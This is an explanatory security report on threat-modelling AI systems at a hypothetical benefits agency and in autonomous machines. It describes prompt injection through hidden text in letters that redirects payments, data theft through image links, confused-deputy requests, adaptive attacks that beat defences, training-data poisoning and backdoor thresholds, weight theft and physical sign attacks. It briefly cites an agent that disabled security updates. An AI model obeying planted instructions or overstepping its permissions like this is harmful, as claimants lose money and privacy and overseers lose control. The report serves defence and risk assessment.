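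Speed matters most for the case agent. If it handles 10,000 letters a month over 21 working days, it processes about 476 a day, or roughly one a minute. A supervisor who notices a fault after two hours has about 120 cases to check. Staff can correct a changed bank account until the payment run begins, but they cannot recall an email. The Australian Signals Directorate and its partners warn that agents can work faster than people can monitor them. They recommend using agents only for low-risk, non-sensitive tasks, but the case agent's work is sensitive and higher-risk.

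### Equal attack rates, unequal losses

Suppose 1 in every 1,000 letters carries hidden instructions, perhaps in print too faint for a clerk to notice, and 5% of these instructions work. These figures are illustrative, like the 10,000 letters a month.

```
10,000 letters × 1/1,000 = 10 attempts a month
10 attempts × 5%         = 0.5 successes a month
```

That is six successes a year, with about a 40% chance of at least one in a given month. The letter sorter and the case agent have the same rate here because the same model reads the same letters.

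A successful attack on the sorter misfiles a letter. A clerk then moves it to the right queue, which might take $20 worth of staff time. A successful attack on the case agent redirects a payment. If the benefit is $1,200 a month and two payments are redirected before anyone fixes the record, the loss is $2,400. The expected cost is therefore $10 a month for the sorter and $1,200 a month for the agent, even though both use the same model with the same weakness.

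The possible loss is also much larger than the average. The agent's account can edit every case, so a hidden instruction in a single letter could tell it to change other claimants' bank details too. If the agent changed 300 records before the evening payment run, the loss at $1,200 each would be $360,000. The possible loss grows with the number of records the account can edit, even if the attack is no more likely to succeed.

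A supplier's test result may show how often a model follows hidden instructions under certain conditions, but the supplier does not know what a particular agency has connected to the model. Two agencies could therefore see the same 5% rate in a test report, and one could reasonably accept the risk while the other refused it.

### Testing for a dangerous combination

Going through seven questions takes time, and designers often want a quicker way to spot a dangerous system. Meta's *Agents Rule of Two* (2025) offers one. It asks whether an agent has any of three properties:

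- It can process untrustworthy inputs.
- It can reach sensitive systems or private data.
- It can change something, or communicate with the outside world.

An agent should have no more than two of these within a session, meaning a continuous run in which the model keeps earlier material in its context. If a task needs all three, the agent must not act without a person's approval or another reliable check. Meta intends the rule to last until researchers can reliably detect and refuse prompt injection.

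The rule grew out of a narrower test by Simon Willison, the software developer who coined the term "prompt injection". *The lethal trifecta for AI agents* (Willison, 2025) warns against combining private data, untrusted content and a way to communicate externally. With all three, an attacker can plant an instruction that makes the model collect private data and send it out. This test covers theft but not sabotage, so an agent that could delete records but not send messages would pass. Meta covered sabotage by adding the ability to change things. Both tests resemble a 2019 rule for programmers working on Chromium, the open-source project behind Google's browser. That rule, quoted in *Chromium Docs* (Willison, 2025), allows code to combine no more than two of untrustworthy inputs, an unsafe programming language and high privilege.

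The case agent has all three properties. Meta describes several ways to remove one of these properties from an email assistant, but most would not suit the agency. Its claimants are the general public, so it could not limit the agent to messages from trusted senders, and an agent confined to a test environment could not update real cases. The remaining option is to restrict what the agent can do, for instance by having a person approve each change and each outgoing email.

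The staff assistant has untrustworthy inputs and access to private data. It appears to lack the third property because its answers go only to caseworkers. But if the screen loads images automatically, a hidden instruction could make the model include an image whose web address contains a claimant's details. Loading the image would send those details to the attacker's server. A link that a caseworker clicks could do the same. Willison reported that researchers had recently found flaws that allowed this general kind of data theft in Microsoft 365 Copilot, GitLab's chatbot and a GitHub tool for connecting models to code. Suppliers fixed nearly all such flaws promptly, usually by blocking the route the data took. So whether the assistant passes the test may depend on a display setting that nobody considered part of the AI system.

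The test also needs judgement. On a literal reading, the letter sorter has all three properties, because strangers write the letters, the letters contain private details, and the label changes a record. Few people would call it dangerous, since it has access only to details that the sender supplied, and the label only decides which clerk reads the letter.

Deciding what counts as "sensitive" proved difficult soon after Meta published the rule. Meta's diagram originally marked every combination of two properties as "safe". Willison (2025), in *Prompt injection*, broadly praised the rule but objected that an agent with untrustworthy inputs and the power to change things can do harm even without private data. Mick Ayzenberg, a security researcher at Meta, replied that sensitive access includes access to any system that matters, so an agent without it could only make changes in a place like an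 isolated test environment. Meta also replaced "safe" with "lower risk" in the diagram.

Ayzenberg's reply answers the objection, but it leaves the designer to decide which systems matter, and a designer would probably not consider a queue label sensitive. If the sorter reads letters in batches of 50 to save money, one letter could contain an instruction to label the other 49 as routine, and urgent hardship claims would wait for weeks.

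The rule can also miss an attack that passes through several systems. If the sorter starts adding a summary of each letter to the case file, an attacker's words can reach the staff assistant looking like the agency's own work. A caseworker may then copy the assistant's answer into a payment form. Each system might satisfy the rule on its own, even though together they read untrusted text, consult private files and change a payment. The safest approach is to apply the rule to the whole chain and to treat anything a model writes after reading untrusted text as untrusted.

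Human review is not a complete safeguard either. Meta acknowledges that a user may blindly confirm a warning. The staff assistant could also repeat a planted sentence, such as "this claimant's identity has already been verified", to a caseworker who relies on it. Meta counts misinformation in an answer as a lower-consequence result of prompt injection, which is probably right for a travel assistant but less convincing for an office whose decisions affect whether people can pay their rent.

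Meta acknowledges that its rule does not cover agents' own mistakes or excessive privileges. The uptime agent that disabled security updates could easily pass, because it had access to important systems and the power to change them but needed no untrustworthy input to do damage. The test works well as an early warning that a system with all three properties needs redesign or close supervision, but a system with two still needs a full threat model.

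### What an attacker knows and can reach

NIST's AI 100-2 report (2025) classifies attacks on machine learning partly by how much the attacker knows. In a white-box attack, the attacker knows everything about the system, including its training data and the model's design. In a black-box attack, the attacker knows little or nothing and may only be able to send inputs and see the outputs. In a grey-box attack, the attacker has partial knowledge, such as the weights but not the training data. NIST considers black-box attacks the most practical because they require only the ordinary interface. Analysts study white-box attacks mainly to see how a system would perform in the worst case.

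The benefits agency would be too optimistic if it treated a claimant with a grudge as a black-box attacker, because it uses a published model. A claimant with some technical skill can download the weights, try hundreds of letters at home and post only the most promising one. Fine-tuning the model, which means training it further on the agency's own material, would make the claimant's copy a less exact match, but that might not be enough protection. NIST describes attackers who develop an input against one model and then use it successfully on another.

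NIST also lists six capabilities that an attacker might have. It drew up this list for predictive AI, which produces labels or numbers, but it notes that generative models can do predictive tasks too, and letter sorting is one. In the benefits agency, the capabilities belong to quite different people:

- Training data control means adding or altering some of the examples a model learns from. Claimants gain this if the agency trains a model on their letters.
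- Model control means altering the weights. The agency's server administrators could do this, and so could the model's supplier.
- Testing data control means altering what the finished model reads. Anyone who can post a letter has it.
- Label limit concerns whether the attacker can also choose the labels on training examples. Claimants cannot, because clerks assign them.
- Source code control means altering the learning software or the libraries it uses, which outside volunteers often maintain.
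- Query access means sending inputs and receiving the model's outputs. Every caseworker has this through the staff assistant.

Insiders are a larger concern for the assistant than for the sorter because caseworkers can query the assistant. Suppose each caseworker may open files for only one region, but the assistant uses its own account, which can open files for every region. A caseworker could then ask the assistant for a neighbour's medical history, even if that file is outside the caseworker's region. The Australian Signals Directorate and its partners call this pattern a confused deputy, in which someone with few permissions gets a trusted agent with more permissions to act for them. The request needs no hidden text or technical skill, and the logs may record only that the assistant opened a file.

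For outsiders, the important difference is whether they can see results. A claimant who posts a letter to the sorter never sees the label, but one who emails the case agent gets a reply and can reword the message and try again. *The Attacker Moves Second* (2025), by Milad Nasr and 13 colleagues, suggests how much this could matter. As Willison recounts, they tested 12 published defences against prompt injection and jailbreaks, using attacks that adjusted after each attempt. Most of the defences were originally reported to stop almost all attacks, but the adaptive attacks succeeded more than 90% of the time against most of them.

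One of the methods used 32 sessions of five rounds each, 160 rounds in total, and used the defended system's output. An attacker would take a long time to send 160 letters to the sorter and would learn almost nothing from it, but could exchange 160 emails with the case agent in a day or two.

Equal attack rates for the sorter and the agent are therefore only a starting assumption. The agent gives outsiders more feedback and more reason to try, since a redirected payment is worth more than a place in a faster queue. If hidden instructions appeared in 1 letter in 200 and 40% of them worked, 20 attacks a month would succeed against the agent instead of 0.5. These figures are illustrative too, and newer defences may do better than those Nasr's team tested. But an agency that measures a 5% success rate with a fixed set of test letters should not expect the rate to stay there once attackers can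 practise.

### When the model stops learning

NIST separates attacks during training from attacks on a finished model. During training, an attacker may corrupt the training data, the weights or the learning software. Once the model is finished, the attacker works through inputs and queries. This separation assumes that training ends before use begins, but whether it does depends on how an agency runs the system.

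According to DoD's guide, the point at which an organisation stops a model's learning affects both the routes an attacker can take and the attack surface (all the places where an attacker could try to get in). The guide treats the choice as an operational risk decision and links it to the department's rules on autonomous weapons, but the same reasoning applies to systems that sort letters.

If the agency freezes the sorter's weights before launch, a letter can affect only how the sorter handles that letter or, at most, its batch. If the agency instead retrains the sorter every night on that day's letters and the clerks' corrections, a malicious letter can affect how it handles other people's letters for months. In a backdoor attack, an attacker could post many letters that pair an odd phrase with a particular kind of request, wait for the model to learn the association, and then use the phrase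 in a later letter to exploit it. NIST considers this attack unusual because it requires control over both the training data and the finished model's input, but nightly retraining gives both to anyone who can post letters. The clerks' labels offer some protection, but NIST also describes poisoning attacks that work with correctly labelled examples.

Freezing the weights also carries a risk. A frozen sorter may misfile a form the agency introduces later, and DoD lists such gradual loss of accuracy among the threats to models in operation. Retraining every three months from a fixed set of letters could be a reasonable compromise, because staff could inspect the set and compare the new model with the old one before switching. DoD calls for organisations to decide the conditions for retraining before operations begin, and considers monitoring and control over configuration changes important whether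 or not the model continues to learn.

A system with frozen weights can still learn. The case agent keeps notes on earlier cases and reads them later. If a letter leads it to record that a certain bank account is "approved for all transfers", that false note can affect later cases. The threat model therefore needs to cover everything that carries over from one session to the next.

### Where the model runs

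An agency that runs the model on its own servers controls the weights, the logs and the choice of version. Outsiders can reach the model only through the letters, emails and records it reads. But the agency has to defend the servers itself, and a dishonest administrator could alter the weights. Theft of the weights matters little if the model is identical to the published one, but much more if the agency has fine-tuned it on case files, because a thief may be able to extract personal details from it.

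A cloud service adds people and connections to the threat model. Letters and case extracts leave the agency's premises, the provider's administrators may be able to read them, and someone who steals an access key may be able to query the model from anywhere. The provider might also replace the model with a newer version that the agency has not tested. However, a large provider may well patch its servers faster than a small agency could. Some attacks need only query access and make the model do as much computing as possible. On the agency's own servers, such an attack would slow the system for everyone, while in the cloud the first sign might be a large bill.

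In a hybrid arrangement, the agency might keep case files on its own servers and use a model in the cloud. Each question to the staff assistant would then send extracts from those files to the cloud. Both the agency's servers and the cloud service need logs, or an investigator may be able to see that an extract left the agency but not what the model did with it.

DoD approves each deployment arrangement differently. Systems on its own hardware go through the standard framework. Cloud systems must follow a separate guide to cloud security requirements, and for hybrid systems the authorising official must produce a suitable set of evidence.

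DoD's rules for cloud services also make approval depend on the information a service will handle. A service with a FedRAMP authorisation counts as approved for public information, which DoD calls Impact Level 2. Sensitive but unclassified information generally requires Level 4, for which the provider must adopt further controls. A team could therefore be allowed to use a cloud model to summarise press releases but not to process personnel records. These levels do not bind a civilian benefits agency, but the same distinction would apply between its public leaflets and its case files.

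Moving a model can unintentionally remove protections. DoD notes that a model may inherit controls from the infrastructure layer, so its own team does not have to build them. For instance, the benefits agency's servers might block all connections to outside addresses, which would stop the staff assistant's screen from loading an attacker's image. If the agency moved the assistant, unchanged, to a cloud service without that block, the assistant would gain a way to send data out.

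### When to redo the threat model

The Australian Signals Directorate and its partners describe a hypothetical organisation that gave a procurement agent broad access to finance systems, email and contracts. The organisation evaluated the agent's permissions only at launch. That assessment may have been accurate at the time, but the organisation never revisited it as other agents came to rely on the procurement agent's outputs. An attacker then took over a minor tool that the agent used, and used it to change contracts and approve payments without setting off an alert.

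An agency can avoid this by listing in advance the events that reopen a threat model. For the benefits agency, they would include:

- A new source of input, such as email attachments as well as posted letters.
- A new tool, or access to another database.
- A new group of users, for example if the agency opens the staff assistant to claimants.
- A new use for an output, including another system that starts to rely on it.
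- A new model version, retraining, or a feature that saves notes between sessions.
- A move to a different host, or a leak of fine-tuned weights.
- Less time for human checks, whether because staff numbers fall or because payments go out sooner.
- A security incident, or a newly published attack on similar systems.

A new use for an output is probably the easiest of these to miss. Suppose the payments team decides that any letter the sorter labels "withdrawal of claim" should close the case automatically. The model, its inputs and its permissions stay the same, but a letter wrongly given that label now stops someone's benefits, when before it only took up a few minutes of a clerk's time.

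The output reviews that DoD recommends should take place at least at every re-authorisation. These reviews would catch slow changes but could come months too late to catch the payments team's decision. The team that maintains the sorter might never hear of that decision, so the system owner needs to arrange for the mail room, the database team and the payments office to report such changes before making them. The authorising official can then decide whether the revised threat model calls for a new approval.

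## Protecting a model's data, weights and inputs

Attackers can interfere at every stage of a model's life: when its training data is collected, when a developer trains it and saves its weights in a file, when an engineer loads the file onto a server, and while it takes in text or images from staff and outsiders, until the agency retires it. Conventional safeguards handle some of these attacks much better than others.

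DoD's tailoring guide has an appendix of controls for each stage, with the same codes as NIST's catalogue. DoD describes the appendix as a starting point and leaves each system's owner to choose the controls that suit the system. One reasonable way to match them to attacks is:

| Stage | Attack | Controls in DoD's appendix | How well conventional controls work |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training | Data poisoning | Provenance (SR-4), supplier assessments (SR-6), integrity checks (SI-7) | Partly: they catch later changes, but not data that was already malicious |
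| Loading | Malicious code in a model file | Validation as genuine (SR-4(3)), no automatic execution (SC-18(4)), malicious code protection (SI-3) | Well |
| Storage and use | Altered weights | Integrity checks (SI-7), tamper detection (SR-9), restrictions on changes (CM-5) | Well, if the approved version was sound |
| Storage and use | Stolen weights | Least privilege (AC-6), encryption of stored information (SC-28(1)), log review (AU-6) | Well, except against the most capable attackers |
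| Use | Copying a model through queries | Monitoring of unusual account use (AC-2(12)), system monitoring (SI-4) | Partly |
| Use | Inputs that mislead a classifier | Input validation (SI-10), system monitoring (SI-4) | Poorly |
| Use | Extraction of training data | Less personal data in training (SI-12(2)), output filtering (SI-15) | Partly |
| Use | Prompt injection | Input validation (SI-10), output filtering (SI-15), system monitoring (SI-4) | Poorly at preventing it, better at limiting the damage |
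| Retirement | Recovery of discarded weights, data or logs | Media sanitisation (MP-6), information disposal (SI-12(3)) | Well, if the agency can find every copy |

### Poisoned training data

An attacker who poisons training data often wants to plant a backdoor, as in the example of the letter sorter that retrains every night. A model with a backdoor can pass ordinary tests because the testers don't know the trigger phrase.

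Researchers used to measure the amount of poisoned text as a share of the training data. This made large models look fairly safe, because even 0.1% of a huge dataset is more text than most attackers could plant. *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* (Souly, Rando and colleagues, 2025) tested the assumption that attackers must poison a fixed share of the data. The team, mainly from the UK AI Security Institute, Anthropic and the Alan Turing Institute, trained 72 language models from scratch, in four sizes from 600 million to 13 billion weights. They mixed 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents into each model's training text to teach it to produce gibberish after a trigger phrase.

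The attack failed with 100 documents but worked with 250 at every model size, even though the largest models had more than 20 times as much clean training text as the smallest. For the 13-billion-weight models, the 250 documents made up 0.00016% of the training text. The researchers found the same pattern when they fine-tuned existing models to comply with harmful requests after a trigger. Raising the number of clean examples from 1,000 to 100,000 made little difference.

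However, teaching a model to produce gibberish is fairly simple. The team did not test whether the backdoor would survive post-training, the further training that turns a raw language model into a usable assistant. In a separate experiment, a backdoor switched the model's language from English to German, and additional training on clean data gradually weakened it.

Two studies from 2026 suggest that backdoors that are more useful to an attacker need more poisoned data. *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning* (2026) tried to plant backdoors in the behaviour of agents. With an ordinary piece of text as the trigger, 250 poisoned documents gave a 0% success rate after post-training in models with 0.6, 1.7 and 4 billion weights. The study trained only one model per setting, so the result is only suggestive.

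*SilentCall* (2026) covers 161 fine-tuning runs on a 4-billion-weight model, testing a backdoor that makes an agent secretly use a tool. No run with fewer than 750 poisoned examples installed the backdoor, even when those examples made up nearly half the training set, and success became common only from about 1,000. The number of poisoned examples again mattered more than their share, but the threshold was several times higher than 250. The attacker also needed at least as many clean examples as poisoned ones. Otherwise, the model misbehaved even without the trigger, which testers could easily catch.

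The number 250 is therefore not a general threshold, but the evidence still supports counting examples instead of measuring percentages. An agency rule that limits unverified data to 0.1% of a training set would allow 1,000 unverified examples in a set of a million, which is about the number at which the SilentCall backdoor began to succeed regularly. A cap on the number of examples from any one source fits the evidence better, although an attacker may be able to pose as several sources.

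Attackers can try to poison a supplier's training data by leaving comments on public web pages. *Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda* (2026) estimates that a planted comment has a 0.13% chance of reaching the final training data. To get 250 poisoned documents into the data, an attacker would need to post on about 192,000 pages (250 ÷ 0.0013), which automated commenting software could do.

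An agency can inspect its own fine-tuning data much more easily than a supplier's web data. Suppose 250 of the agency's 100,000 examples are malicious. A reviewer who reads 500 at random has about a 71% chance of seeing at least one, though the reviewer might not recognise it. If an attacker spread 250 malicious documents through 260 million web pages, a reviewer who read 10,000 pages at random would have about a 1% chance of seeing one.

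DoD's controls deal mainly with where data came from and who has handled it since. To check compliance, an assessor can trace a few random examples back to their recorded sources and recalculate the dataset's hash, a short code computed from a file's contents that changes if anyone alters the file. But a matching hash doesn't show whether the data was already malicious when it was collected.

Attackers can also poison the documents that a trained model looks up. *From AI-Generated Content to Agentic Action* (2026), a survey of attacks on generative AI, cites an experiment in which attacks succeeded more than 90% of the time with only five planted documents per question. If the benefits agency let its staff assistant search a library of policy guidance, a few false notes about one rule could cause caseworkers to refuse valid claims. The agency could protect the library by letting only two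 named editors add to it, but it could not protect the case files this way, because they are supposed to contain letters from the public.

### Code hidden in model files

The model serialization attacks that the U.S. Congress listed in section 1512 are possible because some file formats can store program instructions along with the weights. These attacks resemble malicious email attachments, and conventional controls handle them well. A team can scan the file, refuse formats that allow code, and open unfamiliar files on an isolated machine that holds no passwords. An assessor can test the safeguard by submitting a harmless file that tries to create a text document when loaded, and the safeguard has failed if the document appears.

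DoD lists its general control against malicious code, SI-3, only for deployed systems. Developers often load many downloaded models before they choose one to deploy, so an agency should apply the control during development too.

A scanner may miss malicious code that an attacker has disguised. Scanning also doesn't test the weights, so a file with no malicious code can still contain a model with a backdoor.

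### Altered and stolen weights

Someone with access to a server could alter the weights after an official has approved the model. An integrity check (SI-7) recalculates the file's hash and blocks the file from loading unless the hash matches the approved version's. An assessor can change one character in a test copy and confirm that it fails to load.

DoD includes SI-7 in its list for development but omits it from the list for deployment and use. An owner who worked only from the deployment list might verify the weights at delivery but not afterward. The omission may be an oversight, since that list does include controls that restrict changes and check that security functions work. In its draft overlay, NIST proposes SI-7 for predictive models. An agency can easily repeat the check whenever the model starts.

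Checking a model's weights against a recorded hash is less secure if one administrator can replace both, so different people should control them. The check is also harder to maintain when a model is retrained often. If a letter sorter gets new weights every night, someone has to approve a new hash every morning, or the system will accept whatever the training process produced.

Stolen weights can expose how a model works, as well as the private records used to fine-tune it. In an example from SecurityWeek, criminals could study a fraud-detection model's stolen weights to learn how it detects fraud, and then work out how to avoid detection.

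The research organisation RAND warned in *Securing AI Model Weights* (2024) that protecting the most advanced models may require much more investment than developers make now. *Picking AI's Brain*, a summary by the law firm Hogan Lovells, counts 38 methods of attack in RAND's report. The first categories are running unauthorised code and compromising existing credentials, both familiar to security teams. A later RAND report notes that an organisation can keep weights on central, secured servers, whereas knowledge of how to build a model spreads through documents and conversations.

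A model's weights are often a large file, so limiting how much data can leave the server slows theft. A model with 13 billion weights, at two bytes each, takes up about 26 gigabytes. A thief could copy that in about 43 minutes at 10 megabytes a second. With a limit of one gigabyte a day, the theft would take 26 days, which gives the people reviewing the logs time to notice. Encryption protects the stored file, but the server normally has to decrypt the weights to run the model, so an administrator with enough access could still copy them.

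Model extraction copies a model by collecting its answers to many questions, so an attacker does not need access to the file that holds its weights. DoD's control for unusual account use (AC-2(12)) should detect someone who sends 50,000 questions overnight, but it would probably miss an attacker who spread the same questions across 100 accounts over three months.

### Inputs that mislead a classifier

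A classifier is a model that assigns labels, such as "likely fraud" or "routine". In an evasion attack, the attacker changes an input so that the classifier mislabels it. Altered road signs are the best-known case, but a fraudster could also adjust an invented benefit claim until the model labelled it low-risk.

Conventional input validation (SI-10) checks whether a file has the right format and plausible values, so it stops a claim with a birth date in the future. A misleading claim with a valid format and plausible values passes these checks.

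Defences designed specifically to stop evasion have a poor record. In *The Attacker Moves Second*, Nasr and colleagues note that other researchers have regularly used variants of simple, known attacks to break defences published at leading conferences. Training a model on a fixed set of misleading inputs does not protect it against new ones. Training gives meaningful protection only if the developer keeps generating new attacks as the model learns, and even then only against the kinds of attack used.

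An agency can still require a test by people who adjust their inputs after each failure, and repeat the test when the model changes. NIST's outline calls for vulnerability scans at deployment, after significant changes to a model and at regular intervals. For a safer design that doesn't rely on the label alone, the agency could compare every claim with an employer's payroll records and have caseworkers check a random sample of the claims the model rated low-risk.

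### Personal data in a model's answers

A model may reproduce parts of its training data, or reveal whether a particular person's record was in it. If the benefits agency fine-tuned its staff assistant on case files, a caseworker might recover claimants' details from files they have no permission to open.

NIST would add a control against exfiltration (SC-7(10)), with more frequent tests for more sensitive data. It warns that attackers can extract more when they already know more. A realistic test should therefore give the tester some facts, such as a claimant's name and date of birth. Otherwise, the model would look safer than it is.

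Output filters (SI-15) help with information in a fixed format, such as a nine-digit benefit number, but may miss medical information in a sentence like "she stopped work after her second operation". NIST also proposes differential privacy, a mathematical technique that limits how much any single record can affect the trained model but usually makes the model somewhat less accurate.

Keeping personal records out of the training data is more reliable than either. The assistant can instead look up a file when a caseworker asks about it, using that caseworker's permissions. Conventional access controls then determine who can see each file.

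### Prompt injection and misleading test results

DoD lists "injection attacks" as a threat but does not name prompt injection. Its controls for inputs, outputs and monitoring still apply to it, and suppliers add their own defences. They may word the model's instructions more carefully, train the model on examples of attacks, or use a second model to filter out suspicious text.

Suppliers often test these defences with a fixed collection of known attacks, which can make the defences look much stronger than they are. Nasr and colleagues tested two defences based on carefully worded instructions. Attacks from a standard set succeeded as little as 1% of the time, but attacks that adapted to earlier results succeeded more than 95% of the time. Against a model trained to resist injection, the success rate rose from 2% to 96%. Adaptive attacks got past three of four filters more than 90% of the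 time, and past the fourth 71% of the time.

The team also held a competition with more than 500 participants. On a selected set of tasks and defences, the participants together succeeded every time, while an automated search succeeded 69% of the time. An agency that relies only on automated testing could therefore miss attacks that people would find.

These results are worst cases in some respects. The researchers assumed that the attacker had plenty of computing power, and they gave some attacks the filter's confidence scores. They were testing whether a determined attacker could break each defence, not how much work it would take. They still consider filters useful against unsophisticated attackers.

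Work from 2026 supports the main finding, though the figures are lower in some tests. *Defending against Adaptive Prompt Injection Attacks via Reasoning-enabled Task Alignment* (2026) compares fixed and adaptive attacks on a 4-billion-parameter model protected by existing defences. When the most successful attack of each type was counted for each defence, the average success rate was 21.7% for fixed attacks and 41.8% for adaptive ones. In *PIArena* (2026), defences that worked on one set of tests often failed on others.

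Newer models are harder to hijack, but none is immune. *Scaling Adaptive Prompt Injection Attacks with Agent Swarms* (2026) describes an AI system's attacks on several models. The most resistant, Google's Gemini 4 Argon, withstood 87% of attacks when the attacker could query it up to 150 times, but only 66% at the largest number of queries tested.

### What a filter's pass rate leaves out

The number of attempts matters even if the attacker learns nothing from them. If each attempt has the same chance p of success, independent of the others, the chance of at least one success in n attempts is:

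```
P(at least one success) = 1 - (1 - p)^n
```

If each of n independent attempts has probability p of getting past a filter, the chance that they all fail is (1 - p)^n. For a filter that blocks 95% of malicious inputs, p is 5%. Over 20 attempts, the chance that all fail is 0.95^20, or about 36%, so the attacker has about a 64% chance of getting through at least once.

| Share of attacks the filter blocks | Chance of at least one success in 20 attempts | In 150 attempts | In 1,000 attempts |
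|---|---|---|---|
| 95% | 64% | over 99.9% | over 99.9% |
| 99% | 18% | 78% | over 99.9% |
| 99.9% | 2% | 14% | 63% |
| 99.99% | 0.2% | 1.5% | 9.5% |

The benefits agency's case agent received about 10 hostile letters a month, each with a 5% chance of succeeding. Over a year of 120 attempts, the chance that at least one succeeds is 99.8%, even though this system could meet a requirement that "the filter shall block 95% of malicious inputs".

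The formula is only a rough guide because real attempts are rarely independent. Sending the same email 20 times to a model that always responds in the same way amounts to a single attempt, while an attacker who learns from each failure will do better than the formula predicts. Extra filters can also help less than expected. Two filters that each miss 5% of attacks would together miss only 0.25% if their failures were independent, but Nasr and colleagues got past several filters used together.

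A better requirement would specify how many attempts the tester gets, whether the tester sees the results, and what counts as a failure. For the case agent, it might read: "A tester who sees every reply and sends 1,000 emails must not cause any change to bank details." Passing this test once still wouldn't show that an attacker with 1,000 attempts is unlikely to succeed. To keep that attacker's chance of success below 1%, assuming independent attempts, the system would have to stop about 99.999% of them. Demonstrating that rate with 95% confidence would take roughly 300,000 attempts without a failure.

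Few agencies could run such a test, so they should also limit the number of attempts an attacker gets. The case agent could stop replying to a sender after several suspicious emails. Agencies should also set alerts for failed attempts because, as NIST notes, the response to a command that never runs may still help the attacker refine the next one.

Ordinary program code can enforce some rules more reliably than a model can. *Evaluation of Prompt Injection Defenses in Large Language Models* (2026) tested nine arrangements of defences against more than 20,000 attacks meant to make models reveal secrets. Every defence that relied on the model to protect itself eventually failed. A filter in the surrounding application, which checked each answer before the user saw it, let no secrets through in 15,000 attacks. If those attacks were independent, the true leak rate is probably below 0.02%.

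This is strong evidence for output filtering (SI-15), but the task suited filtering because a program can easily search an answer for a known password. Checking whether a request to change a claimant's bank account is genuine is harder, because a false request may look exactly like a real one.

### Disposing of weights, data and logs

A retired model can still leak information. DoD requires disposal to cover the infrastructure layer and the model's data, weights, test results, web applications and containers (packages that hold a program and everything it needs to run). The test results matter because they describe weaknesses that the replacement may share, especially if it comes from the same supplier.

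DoD follows a National Security Agency manual when erasing or destroying its own storage devices. An agency cannot shred a cloud provider's disks, so it destroys the encryption keys instead, which leaves the stored data unreadable. An assessor can check the record of the keys' destruction and then try to open an old backup. The data can still be exposed if someone kept a copy of a key or if an unencrypted copy of the data exists elsewhere.

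The most likely problem is that the agency will overlook some copies. The benefits agency might delete the staff assistant from its main server but leave fine-tuned weights on a developer's laptop, in last month's backup or with the contractor that did the fine-tuning. The agency needs to keep an inventory of copies from the start, because nobody is likely to remember them all three years later.

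Deleting training records does not remove what a model has learned from them. If a model was trained on case files, the agency should protect its weights as carefully as the files themselves, and destroy them as carefully when they are no longer needed. The dependable way to remove one claimant's data from a model still in use is to retrain from a version that was never trained on that data.

Logs need their own deletion schedule. They may hold caseworkers' questions and long extracts from case files, so keeping them forever creates another store of private information. But investigators may need them if an attack is discovered after the model has been disposed of, and federal rules set minimum retention periods for some logs. DoD does not mention logs in its disposal instructions, although its controls on information retention and disposal (SI-12 and SI-12(3)) can cover them. The system's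 owner should set a deletion date for each type of log before launch and suspend deletion during an investigation.

Finally, the agency has to close the model's accounts and revoke its access keys. Otherwise an attacker who finds an old key could still open the case files after the model is gone.

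## Autonomous vehicles, weapons and industrial equipment

Capture is one of several new problems that arise when a model steers a machine. If a drone crashes in enemy-held territory with its model's weights on board, the agency cannot wipe them as it could when retiring a model on its own server.

An attacker without access to any data can use tape or a printed sheet to change the scene in front of an autonomous machine's camera, and the log will contain only an ordinary picture. Radio links also fail, in bad weather as well as under jamming, so the machine has to behave acceptably when nobody can contact it.

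Updates are also slower than for a web service, which can replace a faulty model in minutes. Vehicles may have to return to a depot, and a change that affects braking or flight needs new safety tests. According to the White House's *Fact Sheet* (2026), the presidential memorandum of 5 June 2026 requires agencies to ensure that no company or other body can disable, degrade or modify an AI system that troops depend on without prior approval. This protects a unit from a supplier who might switch off its equipment. But an urgent security fix is also a modification, so contracts need a way to approve one within hours.

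Finally, operators may be unable to shut down a system safely when they suspect it has been compromised. An office can turn off its letter sorter and sort the post by hand, but a drone falls if its motors stop, and a furnace may overheat if its cooling pump stops. The designer has to choose a fallback for each situation, knowing that an attacker may try to trigger that fallback.

### Attacks on what a machine sees

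Some of the best evidence on these attacks outside the laboratory comes from tests on commercially available cars. Wang, Xie and colleagues tried published academic attacks on the cars' traffic sign recognition (*Revisiting Physical-World Adversarial Attack on Traffic Sign Recognition*, NDSS 2025). Some attacks worked 100% of the time against particular functions of particular systems, but they did not carry over reliably to other systems, and overall success was much lower than earlier research had suggested.

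One likely reason is that many commercial systems remember where they saw a sign until the car has passed it. To hide a stop sign, an attacker then has to fool the camera in every frame, because one correct reading is enough for the car to remember the sign. Faking a sign becomes easier for the same reason. Suppose the car takes 30 frames as it approaches, and that an attack hides a real sign in 95% of frames or creates a false one in 10%. If the frames were independent:

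```
Sign stays hidden in all 30 frames:      0.95^30     = 21%
False sign appears in at least 1 frame:  1 - 0.90^30 = 96%
```

These figures are illustrative. Neighbouring frames look alike, so real results would be less extreme for both attacks, and a car that waits for several matching frames would be harder to fool with a fake. Even so, in this example the attack that scored higher in the laboratory fails most of the time, and the lower-scoring one nearly always works.

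Two earlier experiments tested attacks on sign-recognition models, not on complete commercial cars. In a well-known 2018 study, Eykholt and colleagues put stickers on a stop sign and fooled a classifier in 100% of laboratory images and 84.8% of video frames from a moving car. They had trained the classifier themselves and knew everything about it, and they counted misclassified frames, not whether a car would have stopped. In *Invisible Reflections* (2024), Sato and colleagues aimed infrared laser light, which some cameras can detect but people cannot see, at signs. They reported 100% success indoors and at least 80.5% outdoors with a moving vehicle.

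Written instructions can also mislead machines that use language models to interpret pictures. In *CHAI* (2025), Burbano and colleagues used an automated search to find effective wording for misleading signs. In computer tests of a drone agent that tracks objects, the attack succeeded up to 95.5% of the time, for instance by making the agent mistake an ordinary car for a police car. Signs also misled a small robotic car in physical tests more than 87% of the time. A soldier or a protester could carry out this form of prompt injection by displaying a sign, without touching a computer.

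A buyer should therefore ask for test results from the whole machine. A useful requirement would have testers run 200 approaches at several speeds and in different light, allow them to change their signs after each one, and have them count how often the vehicle does the wrong thing. If it never does, its failure rate under those conditions is probably below about 1.5%.

### When the enemy has the device

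Iran displayed a captured American RQ-170 surveillance drone in 2011 and later claimed to have recovered data from it, which American officials doubted. The loss is greater if a captured drone carries an AI model. If a unit flies 60 drones with the same weights, losing one gives the enemy a copy of the model the other 59 use to recognise vehicles. The enemy can then test camouflage against that copy in a warehouse until it fails to detect a truck.

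Encryption protects a drone's model weights only while the drone is switched off, and only if the key is stored in a tamper-resistant chip. The drone could erase its key after a crash, but the crash may cut the power before the erasure finishes. Erasing the key whenever the radio link fails would be worse, because a jammer could disable the model in flight.

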